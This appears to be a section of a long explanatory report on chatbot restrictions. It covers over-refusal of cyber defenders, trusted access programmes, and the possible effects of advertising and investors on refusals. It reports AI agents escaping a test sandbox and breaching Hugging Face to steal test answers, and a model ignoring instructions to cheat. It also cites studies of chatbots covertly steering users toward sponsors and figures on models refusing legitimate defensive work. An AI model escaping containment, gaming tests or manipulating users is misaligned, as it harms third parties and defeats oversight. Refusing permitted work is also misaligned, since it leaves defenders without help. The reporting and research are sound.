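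GPT-5's reply to the firework question begins with an apology and the words "I can't help with", so phrase matching would count it as a refusal. That would be partly right, because a licensed firework technician who needed the figures would still have to get them from the manufacturer.

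## How restrictions affect cyber defenders and attackers

Unrestricted models are most useful where restricted ones refuse to answer, which happens often in computer security. Someone investigating a break-in has to read the intruder's commands, take apart the malicious software and find the flaw the intruder used. Someone planning a break-in asks about the same things in the same words, so a filter that blocks the attacker's questions tends to block the defender's too.

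### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share open-weight models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, AI agents carried out the entire attack over a weekend. They got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials (the passwords and keys that systems use to identify each other) and moved on to other parts of the network. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through alerts, detected them. The company found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets but hadn't tampered with the public models.

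To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face staff used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models through the providers' paid interfaces. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would usually have expected, and the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

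Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It didn't name the providers that had blocked it or compare GLM-5.2's analysis with a closed model's. Most organisations have far less computing power than Hugging Face. One reader asked under the post whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for them, but the company hadn't tested it.

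Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters off. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face that recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

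OpenAI's technical report in August found that the unreleased model carried out most of the breach. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI also missed several warnings. A monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

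After the break-in, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, a week after Hugging Face had needed that kind of access. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, this let Hugging Face use OpenAI's models without the restrictive safety filters.

The attack used a closed model whose developer had turned off the safeguards. Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. The break-in shows what a capable model can do without usage controls, but it is not a case of open weights helping an attacker. OpenAI maintains that the controls on its public products would have flagged the attack. If an outsider confirmed this, it would be a good argument for those controls. Willison considers the defenders' experience the strongest case yet that unequal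 access to models makes software harder to secure.

### How often models refuse defenders

Before the break-in, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI had measured the same problem on a larger scale in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). They used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from someone doing authorised defensive work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

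The refusal rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weaknesses in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The last row differs from Hugging Face's experience, where providers blocked log analysis. The students' questions about logs had little wording in common with an attack, whereas Hugging Face was submitting the attack itself. In the competition, models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

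Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely. To check, they had the prompts rewritten without the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They seem to have rewritten only the refused prompts, though, and the models would probably have answered some of those on a second try anyway.

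The overall refusal rates are probably too high because Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, phrase matching counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. All three models also date from 2024.

### How current models behave

More recent closed models refuse much more security work than that. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten models on 430 pieces of software with known flaws. Each model got three separate requests per flaw:

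- Find the flaw and explain it.
- Write a proof of concept, which is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real.
- Write an exploit that does something useful to an attacker, such as gaining access.

The researchers counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. A proof of concept can be either, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to a working attack. The researchers treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

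Five of the seven closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused every risky request but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Of the three open-weight models, which each received 1,290 requests, GLM-5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten.

The open models completed 62% to 68% of the safe tasks whose results the researchers could check, more than any closed model, and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. The closed models completed fewer safe tasks partly because they refused so often. Opus 5.5 accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests, but it succeeded on 78.1% of the checked ones it accepted.

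How over-cautious the closed models look depends on where the line is drawn between safe and risky. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430 requests to explain a flaw. Its other supposed mistakes were refusals to write the 157 low-risk proofs of concept, and a company that would rather not write those for strangers could call its record almost perfect. Any two experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, although their scores fell on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time. Opus 5.5's record is harder to defend because it refused about half of the requests to explain a flaw, which count as safe wherever the line is drawn.

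Provider filters, including automatic switches to a weaker model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so these results reflect the companies' policies at the time as much as the models themselves.

Saebo and colleagues also repeated 50 of the tasks with an introduction, such as a claim to be on a security team or to be testing a client's systems. Three of the five models they tried barely changed. Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests (between 37.0% and 50.7%, down from 53.4%) and still refused all the risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests (as few as 20.8%, down from 54.5%). Stating a purpose therefore still didn't help honest users of Opus 5.5, but it could help dishonest users of Terra. Neither model could check the claim.

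The safety organisation SaferAI found a similar split when it evaluated GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on security and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks, and SaferAI was worried by this willingness to answer, which had made the model useful to Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the security test on it.

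Its successor, GLM-5.3, behaves in the same way. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, although Irregular had told it not to. That should concern defenders too, because a security team might give such a model access to its most sensitive systems.

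### Trusted access programmes

Since filters cause nearly all the refusals, providers can offer defenders a version with looser ones. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from May involving one published software flaw. Asked for a proof of concept, the ordinary GPT-5.5 either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a check for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the proof of concept. It still declined to try the attack on a live address, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber would do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

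OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and runs it in two tiers. Blue covers most defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response, and Red covers authorised attacks on a client's or the user's own systems. Approved users have to turn on the looser filters, and some safeguards still apply.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, has three tiers for the company's newest models. Anthropic says ordinary secure programming needs no approval. Applicants go through identity checks, describe their work and vouch for their own security measures.

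These programmes would have solved Hugging Face's problem only if it had joined before the attack, since OpenAI reviews every application and does not guarantee approval, even to paying customers. They have other limits too:

- Individuals get less. They can apply for Blue but not Red, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard filters for anyone without Red. At Anthropic, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain software can get only the Defense tier.
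- Companies can't pass the access on. A firm that sells a security product may not build Daybreak into it, although OpenAI has a separate programme for partners.
- The data still go to the provider. Approval does not include an agreement that OpenAI will keep no records, so a team investigating a break-in might have to send it stolen credentials.

A customer can also lose access, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June. Vetting can be careless, as it was for many of the contractors who used Anthropic's models without biology filters.

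### Who gains more

The open letter of July 2026 argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that publishing the weights helps defenders more than attackers. There is good evidence that it helps defenders to some extent. Besides Hugging Face's experience, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

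Open models are also cheap, which helps small organisations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the cost of running a simulated attack on a company network. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek got less far than the others. But attackers pay the same low prices, and AISI's testers found that the open models' safeguards hardly hindered their simulated attack.

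Attackers gain more as models get better at writing exploits, and the evidence on this has changed fastest. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not run arbitrary code on any of the 41 targets in ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for real flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models averaged 20 targets with their safeguards off. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts when Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's time.

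Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making Z.ai's model look dangerous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no such interest. It also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for security tasks, about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The gap is wider on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so success there doesn't mean a model could beat a well-defended company. None of these tests measured how often criminals use open models, or how many attacks defenders have stopped with them.

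Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, expects defenders to have the advantage because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week. Both points are fair, but they apply to different defenders. Hugging Face could get a new model running on its own servers during an attack, but few hospitals could.

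The comparison also depends on what each side would use if nobody published the weights. An attacker could still try to get past a closed model's safeguards, and the research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways to do so with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the provider can fix those weaknesses and ban the account. A defender could apply for trusted access. Open weights therefore matter most to people whom providers turn away or never vet, including criminals, volunteer programmers and small firms. If trusted access reached most legitimate defenders quickly, they would need open weights much less, while attackers would need them as much as before. As long as Opus 5.5 refuses half of all requests to explain a flaw and approval requires a review, the letter's argument is fairly strong.

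The letter's signatories make a stronger case that defenders need capable models than that this requires publishing the weights. Amodei's main example, in which a vaccine takes years and a weapon doesn't, fits computer security less well than biology. A software company can often send out a fix within days, and OpenAI points out that network providers can block likely attacks while customers are still installing it. In computer security, it matters more whether defenders get the strongest models long enough before attackers do.

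In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so that they could fix flaws before malicious actors got similar models. About four months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous generation of open models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

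An open-weight developer can also give defenders a head start. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let selected security partners use the model in controlled conditions during that time. Two weeks may be enough for those partners to look for flaws in their own software, but it gives their customers very little time to install the fixes.

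## How advertising affects chatbot restrictions

Providers say their chatbots refuse some requests to protect people from attackers and other dangerous users, but some people suspect a commercial motive as well. They argue that advertisers dislike appearing beside disturbing material, so a company that depends on advertising will make its chatbot avoid it, and that some refusals therefore do more to protect revenue than to keep people safe.

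Advertising could affect a chatbot in three ways:

- Placement: the company shows no ads in conversations about certain subjects.
- Subject matter: the model refuses or steers away from those subjects.
- Recommendations: the answers favour products whose makers have paid.

The argument is about subject matter, but nearly all the evidence is about placement and recommendations.

### The economics of moderation

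Economists have worked on a similar question about social media. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model a site whose potential users range evenly from the mildest opinions (x = 0) to the most extreme (x = 1). Each person gains αx from posting, so people with extreme opinions enjoy it more. Reading is worth v, minus the annoyance of every post more extreme than the reader's own opinions. The site deletes everything beyond a cutoff y, and the people whose posts it deletes leave. For anyone else, joining is worth:

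U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

People join if their net benefit from doing so is at least zero. An ad-funded site earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. Deleting extreme posts drives away the people who wrote them but attracts milder people. This increases the total number of users when α is below √(2v), and the best cutoff is then √(2v). A subscription site also has to choose a price. If it moderates at all, its best cutoff is √(2v/3), which is stricter than the ad-funded site's.

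The table shows the results when v is 0.18.

| | Ad-funded site | Subscription site |
|---|---|---|
| Posting matters little (α = 0.1) | Deletes posts by the most extreme 40%; the other 60% join | Deletes posts by the most extreme 65%; the other 35% join |
| Posting matters more (α = 0.4) | Deletes posts by the most extreme 40%; the other 60% join | Deletes nothing; only the most extreme 24% join |

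When α is 0.4, the subscription fee puts off people with mild opinions because they get less out of the site. The remaining users mind each other's posts less, so the company would gain little by deleting any. A site funded by advertising is therefore more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, though subscription sites that do moderate are stricter.

Liu and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the written policies of 103 social media sites. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. The ad-funded sites tended to have looser policies than the subscription ones, as predicted, though the researchers don't consider this conclusive.

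The advertisers in this model pay per user and don't care what they appear beside. The site deletes posts to please its readers. A 2020 model by Madio and Quinn is closer to the popular argument, because its advertisers care about content and the site moderates to attract them.

Neither model fits a chatbot well. ChatGPT's users don't read each other's conversations, and someone who asks about a massacre presumably wants to know about it. Advertisers still dislike the subject, but the company can leave the ad out of that conversation. It then earns nothing from a reply that cost money to produce, so it still has some reason to prefer conversations that can carry ads.

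### Advertiser boycotts

Social media companies have faced pressure from advertisers for years. In 2017, large brands pulled their ads from YouTube after journalists found them running beside extremist videos. YouTube responded largely by tightening the rules on which videos could earn advertising money. Many people who made videos for a living then avoided swearing and grim subjects to protect their income. Advertisers could influence chatbots more strongly, because the company that would lose the advertising money also controls the answers.

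Advertiser boycotts don't always work. More than 1,000 companies joined one against Facebook in July 2020 over hate speech, but Facebook's revenue still grew by about a fifth that quarter because it had millions of smaller advertisers. When IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising on X in November 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, publicly insulted them. Advertisers have more influence when a company badly needs their business and its owner minds losing it.

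### OpenAI's advertising rules

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026), OpenAI announced plans to show adults in the United States ads below ChatGPT's answers if they used the free version or Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. More expensive plans would have no ads. OpenAI also promised not to show ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

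The rules have changed often since then:

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | The US test begins |
| March | OpenAI publishes its first full advertising policy |
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocks ads by default |
| July | OpenAI clarifies which financial and health advertisers it may accept, and where |
| August | OpenAI permits ads for legal services in the US and launches ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
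| September | OpenAI reserves the right to decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | OpenAI gives more detail on where ads may appear |

The April change matters most here because it let ads into conversations that OpenAI had previously treated as too sensitive. OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told Marketing Brew, for its article *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, that ads might now appear beside general questions about exercise, diet or budgeting. Marketing Brew also compared the policy with an archived copy and found that OpenAI had added "personal health conversations" to the contexts where it shows no ads. The current rule therefore keeps ads out of conversations where people describe their own illness, but not out of every conversation about health.

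The November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) has two lists of conversations that carry no ads. The first, whose stated purpose is to help advertisers avoid unsuitable placements, covers "brand-unsafe" contexts, including sexual content, graphic violence, profanity, weapons, gambling, alcohol, political campaigning, contentious social issues, and conversations centred on wars or disasters. The second covers people in a vulnerable state, such as those who are grieving, lonely, seriously ill or in urgent legal trouble. Ads may still appear when a listed subject is mentioned only in passing, but they can be excluded even if the conversation is fictional.

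OpenAI gives advertisers' preferences as a reason for the rules, which confirms that those preferences affect where ads appear. But the lists cover far more than the topics ChatGPT refuses to discuss. ChatGPT will explain a war or the odds in roulette, and a rule against showing ads in such conversations would be pointless if it refused to have them. The rules contain nothing about changing the answers.

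Some advertisers also want to advertise closer to sensitive subjects. Holly Dunn of the advertising agency Havas told Marketing Brew that the agency had been "pushing" OpenAI to accept pharmaceutical brands, which already advertise on chatbots for doctors. Drug companies would want a chatbot that discusses illness, so their money would push OpenAI to let it discuss medicine more openly, though perhaps not more impartially. Financial firms were more cautious.

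OpenAI may eventually leave more of these choices to advertisers. According to Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, OpenAI is reportedly working on a tool that would let them pick the contexts they want to avoid. Advertisers would then have less reason to object to ChatGPT having those conversations.

### Who sees the ads, and how often

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the first audit of ChatGPT's ads, published in August. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races, held more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Three of them, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), discussed who sees the ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October article for the Brookings Institution, an American think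 tank.

Accounts representing poorer people saw more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, so the odds fell by about 18% for every extra $10,000. The researchers can't say why. They found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

The audit also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. This is independent evidence about the page layout, but it doesn't show whether an answer would have been different without the ad below it.

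Marketing firms report much higher ad frequencies. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* is based on more than 401,000 prompts from May and June. Similarweb's *How ChatGPT Ads Are Reshaping Paid Search* reports ads in roughly 26% of US desktop conversations in both May and June, but also states that the share nearly doubled between the two months.

Both firms sell marketing tools or data, so they benefit when companies believe ChatGPT advertising is growing fast. They also count different things, and prompts about shopping attract more ads. The audit's figures work out to about three ads per hundred conversations.

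### Whether ads change the answers

Several experiments have tested what happens when a company tells its chatbot to promote sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

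Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Claude was among the models that recommended the sponsored flight least often, but in a test of disclosure it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 recommended a harmful sponsored service, such as a predatory loan, in 71% of trials.

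Users can sometimes remove a chatbot's preference for sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the work on twelve models and found that a short request for a table removed it, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Few people would think to ask for one, though, because most wouldn't know that the chatbot was favouring sponsors.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether chatbots can steer people toward sponsored products. In two experiments with 2,012 participants, people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be sponsored. With ordinary search placement, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected if sponsorship made no difference. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored"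 label didn't significantly reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% noticed.

Disclosure links may not help much either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study of chatbot advertising, many more participants used the chat to ask about the ads or try to get rid of them than clicked the disclosure link.

These results are a strong reason to keep sponsors out of the system prompt, but they don't describe how ChatGPT's ads work. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems and the chat model can't see them unless the user shares one with it. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom model uses the conversation to work out what the user wants and runs the auction among advertisers. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the model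 that writes the answer has no sponsor to favour.

None of these experiments measured refusals either. They show that a chatbot can sell things when its operator tells it to, but a company could use a chatbot this way without changing how readily it discusses sex, drugs or war.

### Promises about advertising

OpenAI's central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also says that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March 2026, it reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that the test had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Those metrics measure whether people still trusted ChatGPT, and they may miss influence that users don't notice, since Salvi's participants mostly failed to notice that a chatbot was steering them.

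Critics doubt that the promise will last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024 and introduced ads less than two years later, as The New Republic recalls in *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way*. Writing for the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, dfewer argues in *Advertising Will Change AI* that advertisers become a second customer with more money than the first, so the developer gradually starts serving them instead. People also tell ChatGPT about their medical fears and religious doubts. A researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the ads, quoted in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, thought that advertising built on such conversations could manipulate them "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

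*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. This is a fair objection to the rules on ad placement. A mistake would put an ad beneath a painful conversation, though it wouldn't by itself change the answer.

The most direct accusation comes from *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive. It claims that the way ChatGPT mentioned brands and cited sources began to shift on 1 December 2025, and calls this a "smoking gun". The timing is weak evidence because OpenAI redirected its resources to improving ChatGPT around the same time, which could easily have changed how it mentioned brands. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* dates this "code red"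 to 2 December. The same article notes reports from that month that OpenAI's models might give priority to sponsored content. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, responded in January by repeating that ads would not influence answers.

Anthropic promotes its chatbot as ad-free. Its Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 showed a man asking a chatbot for advice and getting a plug for a dating site in the middle of the reply. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the advertisement "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of its answers, according to The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*. Google shows ads in the AI summaries on its search page but has denied plans for them in its Gemini chatbot. Microsoft has run ads in Copilot since 2023.

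Forrester, a consultancy, predicts in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* that Anthropic will eventually reverse its position on ads too, because the cost of running these models will force companies to find other revenue. That is speculation, but Anthropic and OpenAI could each drop their promises if their business plans change.

### How to test the claim

Some evidence counts against the claim that advertising is the main reason chatbots refuse. Anthropic carries no ads, yet its models had by far the highest odds of refusing in the protein-design tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused two thirds of the hard health prompts in a study from January 2026, before ChatGPT showed its first ad. OpenAI might have made its models cautious to please future advertisers, but that can't explain Anthropic's refusals. Investors, payment firms and app stores may also prefer cautious chatbots, whether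 or not a company sells ads.

Advertising could still make a chatbot somewhat more restrictive. One way to test this is to ask ChatGPT the same questions with and without ads on the free plan, where users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages and the loss of some tools. Comparing the free and paid versions is less reliable because paying customers may get a different model, which could explain any difference in the answers.

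Researchers could open several hundred free accounts, choose at random which ones go ad-free, and send them all the same questions on the same days. Half of the questions would cover subjects that OpenAI lists as carrying no ads, such as gambling, war and bereavement, and the rest would cover ordinary subjects. Reviewers who didn't know which accounts had ads would mark each reply for refusals, evasions and product recommendations. If the ad-free accounts refused 10% of the time, the researchers would need about 3,800 replies from each group to have a good chance of detecting a 12% refusal rate in the accounts with ads. The August audit held more than 16 times as many conversations as both groups combined would need, so the cost shouldn't be prohibitive.

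This test would miss the effect of advertising if OpenAI trained a single model to suit advertisers and gave it to everyone, because accounts with and without ads would get the same cautious answers. Comparing countries where ads started at different times would fail for the same reason.

To detect that kind of change, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT's current answers with ones saved before February 2026, and check whether it has become more guarded on subjects advertisers avoid than on equally sensitive ones they don't mind. New versions of a model change many things at once, so Claude, which has no ads, would be a useful comparison. OpenAI could also let outside auditors check whether advertising revenue affects how it trains its models or decides which version to release.

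## How investors, courts and governments affect chatbot restrictions

A company that carries no advertising still needs investors' money, a way to take payments, a place in the app stores and permission to operate. Whoever controls one of these can press the company to make its chatbot more cautious. Users, business customers and sometimes governments press for fewer restrictions. The evidence for these pressures varies widely in strength and is weakest for investors.

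### What investors have asked for

Shareholders can influence a company by voting, withholding money or complaining in private. Private complaints seldom leave a record, but a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file an S-1, a prospectus that lists the main risks to its business. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) became public on 20 May, a few months after SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, the developer of Grok. Anthropic's became public on 26 October.

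SpaceX warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which are less reserved than the standard settings. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company as saying that such modes could lead to lawsuits, "user or advertiser backlash", and limits on selling its products in some countries or "through certain partners". Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* reports that an earlier draft mentioned losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in January.

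Anthropic spent 93 pages describing risks to investors, compared with SpaceX's 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risks include harm to children and that Claude might influence someone at risk of suicide. Anthropic also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Restrictions can therefore cost investors money as well as save it.

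These passages are weak evidence of investor pressure. They show what executives think could hurt the share price, and American law requires companies to disclose such risks whether or not a shareholder has complained. A Morningstar analyst says in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a safety failure hurts investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers. If so, investors mostly pass on pressure that comes from courts, regulators and customers.

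Outside shareholders also have little formal power over these companies. Anthropic's founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while Google and Amazon will hold shares without votes, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes. Investors could still refuse to provide more money, but that threat works best on a company that is short of cash. In June 2026, Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

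No known document shows an investor asking an AI company to make its chatbot refuse something. In the written demands that are public, investors ask for information instead. In 2023 and 2024, the American investment firm Arjuna Capital put proposals to shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta asking for reports on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and the shareholders voted them down. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* covers a letter in which SOC Investment Group pressed SpaceX about staff leaving xAI and how SpaceX accounted for xAI's value.

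Some investors back the opposite approach, including those who funded Venice and Hartford's uncensored models.

Investors have more visible influence when they are also business partners. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, where it adds filters and requires customers to apply for permission to weaken them. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. Amazon's warning to the White House about Claude Fable 5's safeguards may be the closest recorded case of an investor causing a restriction, although Amazon had other interests, including its own competing models.

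### OpenAI's plan for adult content

The best evidence of investor pressure is OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. Sam Altman announced it in an October 2025 post, which Tangermann quotes in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*. Altman wrote that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", including by allowing "erotica for verified adults". He promised the change for December, but the company later postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

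The first strong opposition came from OpenAI's own advisers and staff. *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes a January meeting where the company's council on well-being learned that the plan was going ahead and unanimously objected. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access, and one said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Staff worried about compulsive use and about users moving on to more extreme material.

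OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given as many as 12 million of them access to erotic text. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof. It planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video.

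In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode, saying it had more important work. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from all three groups, and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. According to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed only that the model was "on hold".

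There is very little evidence for the claim about investors. Babel's *OpenAI відклала випуск «дорослого режиму» для ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, attributes it to two unnamed people, who said that the chatbot's flirting had worried some investors. None of the reports names an investor or describes what anyone asked OpenAI to do. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said publicly in October 2025 that Microsoft would not build chatbots for erotica, but he expected other companies to do so.

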